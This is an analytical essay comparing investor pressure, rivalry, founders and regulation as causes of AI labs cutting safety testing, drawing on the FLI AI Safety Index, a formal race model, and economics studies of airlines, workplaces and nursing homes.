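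Investors and rivals were both pressing xAI when it launched Grok 4. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described the company as racing OpenAI and Anthropic while trying to fulfil investors' "wild expectations". xAI's conduct a year later could help to separate the two pressures. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reports that xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026, a month after SpaceX raised $75 billion, again without a model card. The article appeared on a minor news site and is thin evidence, but if it is right, having plenty of cash didn't make xAI any more forthcoming.

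### Nine labs on one scale

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more of safety than system cards do. Seven outside experts graded nine labs on 37 indicators, including testing, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, where 4 is an A.

| Lab | Main source of money before June 2026 | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
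| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Parent's profits | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Parent's profits | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | Outside investors | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent's profits | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | Outside investors, then SpaceX | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | 0.47 | F | D |
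| Mistral | Outside investors | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The five labs that relied on outside investors have an average score of 1.36, and the three with a profitable parent average 1.40. Anthropic, which scored best, and Mistral, which scored worst, both relied on outside investors, so the need to raise money doesn't explain the difference between them.

DeepSeek's F is especially hard to blame on outside investors, because its founder's fund was still paying for everything when it earned the grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about two weeks before news that DeepSeek's first outside funding round had closed.

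These scores are limited evidence. The five labs that answered the institute's questionnaire also got the five highest scores, so the index partly measures openness. The reviewers also thought that Chinese labs' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round, although the outside reviewers set the grades.

A cruder comparison relies less on the reviewers' judgement. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI depended on funding rounds, but all four labs faced the same rivals.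 Some named competitors as the reason, as OpenAI does in its clause on rivals' releases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the institute that "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

The labs' offers to pause also suggest that rivalry, more than investors, keeps them from pausing. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said they could support a pause if well-resourced labs in several countries, including China, stopped too. None of them asked for protection from shareholders. However, a company has reason to blame rivalry, since "our competitors won't stop" sounds better in public than "our shareholders won't like it".

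Labs would underinvest in safety to some extent even if their owners were perfectly patient. Trout points out that safety research helps rivals as well as the lab that pays for it, so each lab has a reason to wait for someone else's results. A bad accident at one lab would also damage the reputation of all the others, so no lab would bear all of the harm.

### A race needs money

The comparison across labs has a weakness. Google and Meta compete with investor-funded labs, so investors in those labs could make Google hurry without owning any Google shares. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI developers and helps to show how.

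Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e is its "enmity" toward rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

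Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s. Or it can cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, finish first and expect about s − Δ. It accepts defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

So a larger lead allows the leader to be safer. Its safety level can be at most Δ/e, unless its lead is larger than e, in which case it can be completely safe.

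| What changes | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Chance that the winner's AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Investors fund the follower, which halves the gap | 0.15 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Investors fund the leader, which pulls further ahead | 0.45 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Each team has more to lose if the other wins | 0.30 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Each team owns part of the other | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% |

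No investor in this table asks anyone to cut safety. The investors in the second row may think they are backing the more careful team, yet they halve the chance of a good outcome. A supporter of Anthropic could have made things worse in this way in 2021, though the model leaves out the possibility that Anthropic's example also raised other labs' standards.

Shares raise e, the loss a lab suffers if a rival wins, because staff whose wealth is tied up in one lab lose much of it if another lab wins. Investors with stakes in several labs have a lower e, but they don't set launch dates. OpenAI's charter once offered a way to lower e directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes its promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that came close to building AGI first. If a lab meant this and its rivals believed it, its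 e would be close to zero.

"Racing to the Precipice" also finds that danger generally grows as more teams compete and, more surprisingly, as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that can see it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to take the lead. Labs publish benchmark scores partly to impress customers and investors, and rivals read them too.

OpenAI's testing history fits the model fairly well. OpenAI tested longest when no rival had anything as good as GPT-4, and cut its testing once several labs were close behind. Anthropic's current policy, under which it would delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead, closely matches the model's formula. But OpenAI's valuation also rose over the same years, and the model is highly simplified. It has one finish line, whereas labs release new AI models every few months and can withdraw faulty ones. It also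 assumes that all safety work slows a lab down, which isn't true of work that makes a product more reliable.

Some of the money investors gave Anthropic may be helping its competitor xAI pay for the next Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to *Initial public offering of SpaceX*. That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times xAI's revenue in 2025. By the third quarter SpaceX's AI revenue had reached $7.6 billion, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, listed computing leases among the causes.

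Rivalry can explain why each lab hurries, while investors explain why so many labs can afford to compete. Removing pushy investors from one lab's board would change little in such a race, though a general shortage of capital might change a lot.

### What financial pressure does elsewhere

There are too few AI labs for good statistics. Economists have had more success studying airlines, factories and nursing homes, where accidents are common enough to count.

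Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits later had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. The link may not be causal, because poor management could lead to both losses and accidents.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) got closer to cause and effect in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They studied events that changed how much cash a company had but not its attitude to safety, such as a temporary American tax break in 2004 that let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Workplace injury rates fell after companies received such windfalls and rose after events that reduced their cash. Companies with more debt also had more injuries.

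These results apply best to a lab that is short of money, and OpenAI is closer to that than Anthropic is. They also suggest that investors can make a company safer just by giving it money, which critics of investors tend to overlook.

Earnings targets are a different kind of pressure, and they can affect companies with plenty of cash. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) compared injury rates at companies that exactly met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them easily. About one worker in 24 was injured each year in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly 12%. The first group had given staff heavier workloads and cut discretionary spending.

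Bad management alone does not easily explain the pattern, since companies that missed their forecasts, presumably the worse-run ones, had fewer injuries. Stein's theory that managers borrow from the future also predicts it. Caskey and Ozel found the effect was stronger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury record. Labs have very little of either protection. Anthropic will publish its first annual results as a listed company early next year, so analysts' forecasts will soon start to matter there.

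Ownership also matters, but studies of private equity firms, which buy whole companies and usually sell them within several years, have reached opposite conclusions. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) examined American nursing homes. Healthier patients tended to go to homes that private equity owned, which would make those homes look safer than they were. The study corrected for this using the distance from a patient's home to the nearest such facility, which affects where people go but shouldn't otherwise affect how ill they are. For patients whose choice depended on distance, private equity ownership raised the death rate by 11%. The homes also cut nursing staff.

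Yet Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth, and stayed lower, after private equity firms bought listed companies. The buyouts may have freed managers from pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, which would fit Caskey and Ozel's result.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if we ask who pays for harm. An injured worker costs the employer money in lost work and insurance. When a nursing-home patient dies a few months early, the owner loses very little, and a government programme pays most of the bills. The same kind of owner therefore had reason to improve safety in one industry and neglect it in the other. Labs face both situations, because some AI accidents hurt paying customers and others hurt strangers.

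In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied how a stock market listing affects a company's research. Companies that list differ from companies that don't, so he compared those that completed a listing with those that filed for one and withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the stock market falls in the weeks after they file, which is unrelated to the quality of their research, so Bernstein used those falls as a source of chance variation in which companies listed. After listing, the patents that a company's own inventors produced were about 40% less influential, measured by later citations. Many of the best inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying other companies' technology.

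Long-term safety research resembles the exploratory work that declined in Bernstein's sample, and Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares and leave. A lab can't buy a safety culture the way it can buy a patent. However, the companies Bernstein studied were mostly far smaller than Anthropic, and their founders seldom held 50.1% of the votes.

In these studies, pressure from earnings targets or new owners typically changed injuries or deaths by about a tenth. Cutting a two-week test by a tenth would shorten it by about a day and a half, which nobody outside a lab would notice. OpenAI cut testing from six months for GPT-4 to about one week for GPT-4o, a reduction of 96%. Testing time and injury rates aren't directly comparable, and GPT-4o was less novel than GPT-4. Still, either financial pressure is far stronger at labs than at ordinary companies, or most of the cut had other causes.

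Financial pressure could affect safety more at AI labs than at airlines or factories. Those industries have inspectors, insurers with decades of claims data, and courts experienced in judging reasonable care, all of which limit how much a company can cut safety when money is tight. Labs have had few such limits. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and described most risk management in the industry as voluntary.

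### Founders, governments and the price of researchers

Some leaders would probably hurry even without rivals or investors. Musk has warned for years that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and with 82.4% of SpaceX's votes he could publish a thorough safety report with every Grok release if he wanted to. Neither shareholders nor a shortage of money prevents him, so leadership is the simplest explanation for xAI's conduct.

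Liang seems equally single-minded. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang told prospective DeepSeek investors, who might have preferred to hear about profits, that the company would do anything that makes its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. DeepSeek has published no safety framework.

Investors may still influence which founders get to run a large lab. A founder who wants to move slowly will usually raise less than one who promises tenfold growth. Safe Superintelligence, which has promised to hold off on products, has raised a small fraction of what Anthropic has. Investors could therefore speed up the whole industry without changing any founder's mind, and a study of one lab's behavior before and after a funding round would not detect this.

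Governments have pressed labs to loosen their limits, but have also restricted their models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two of its limits. Yet the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later imposed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI, and all gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Since Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, which have rich parent companies, did the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't, defence contracts and politics look like better explanations for the reversals than funding.

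Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation was to blame for the labs' poor grades. But Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has the most developed AI law. Much of that law hadn't taken effect when the reviewers did their work, so Mistral's score is weak evidence of what strict rules would achieve.

Competition for staff is the explanation hardest to separate from valuation. Felstead cites a report that Meta offered more than $200 million to hire one engineer from Apple. Few independent labs could pay that in cash, but one could offer $100 million of shares to someone who expects the price to double. A lab whose valuation stops rising has to offer more shares or lose people, so it would care about its valuation even if it never needed to sell another share to an investor. Google and Meta can pay in cash or in shares that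 trade every day, so a bad quarter hurts their hiring less.

DeepSeek will soon offer an unusual before-and-after comparison, because the next edition of the institute's twice-yearly grades will be the first since the company took outside money. Liang designed the first funding round to keep shareholders quiet, so any change could be slow to appear, and DeepSeek's score of 0.47 has very little room to fall.
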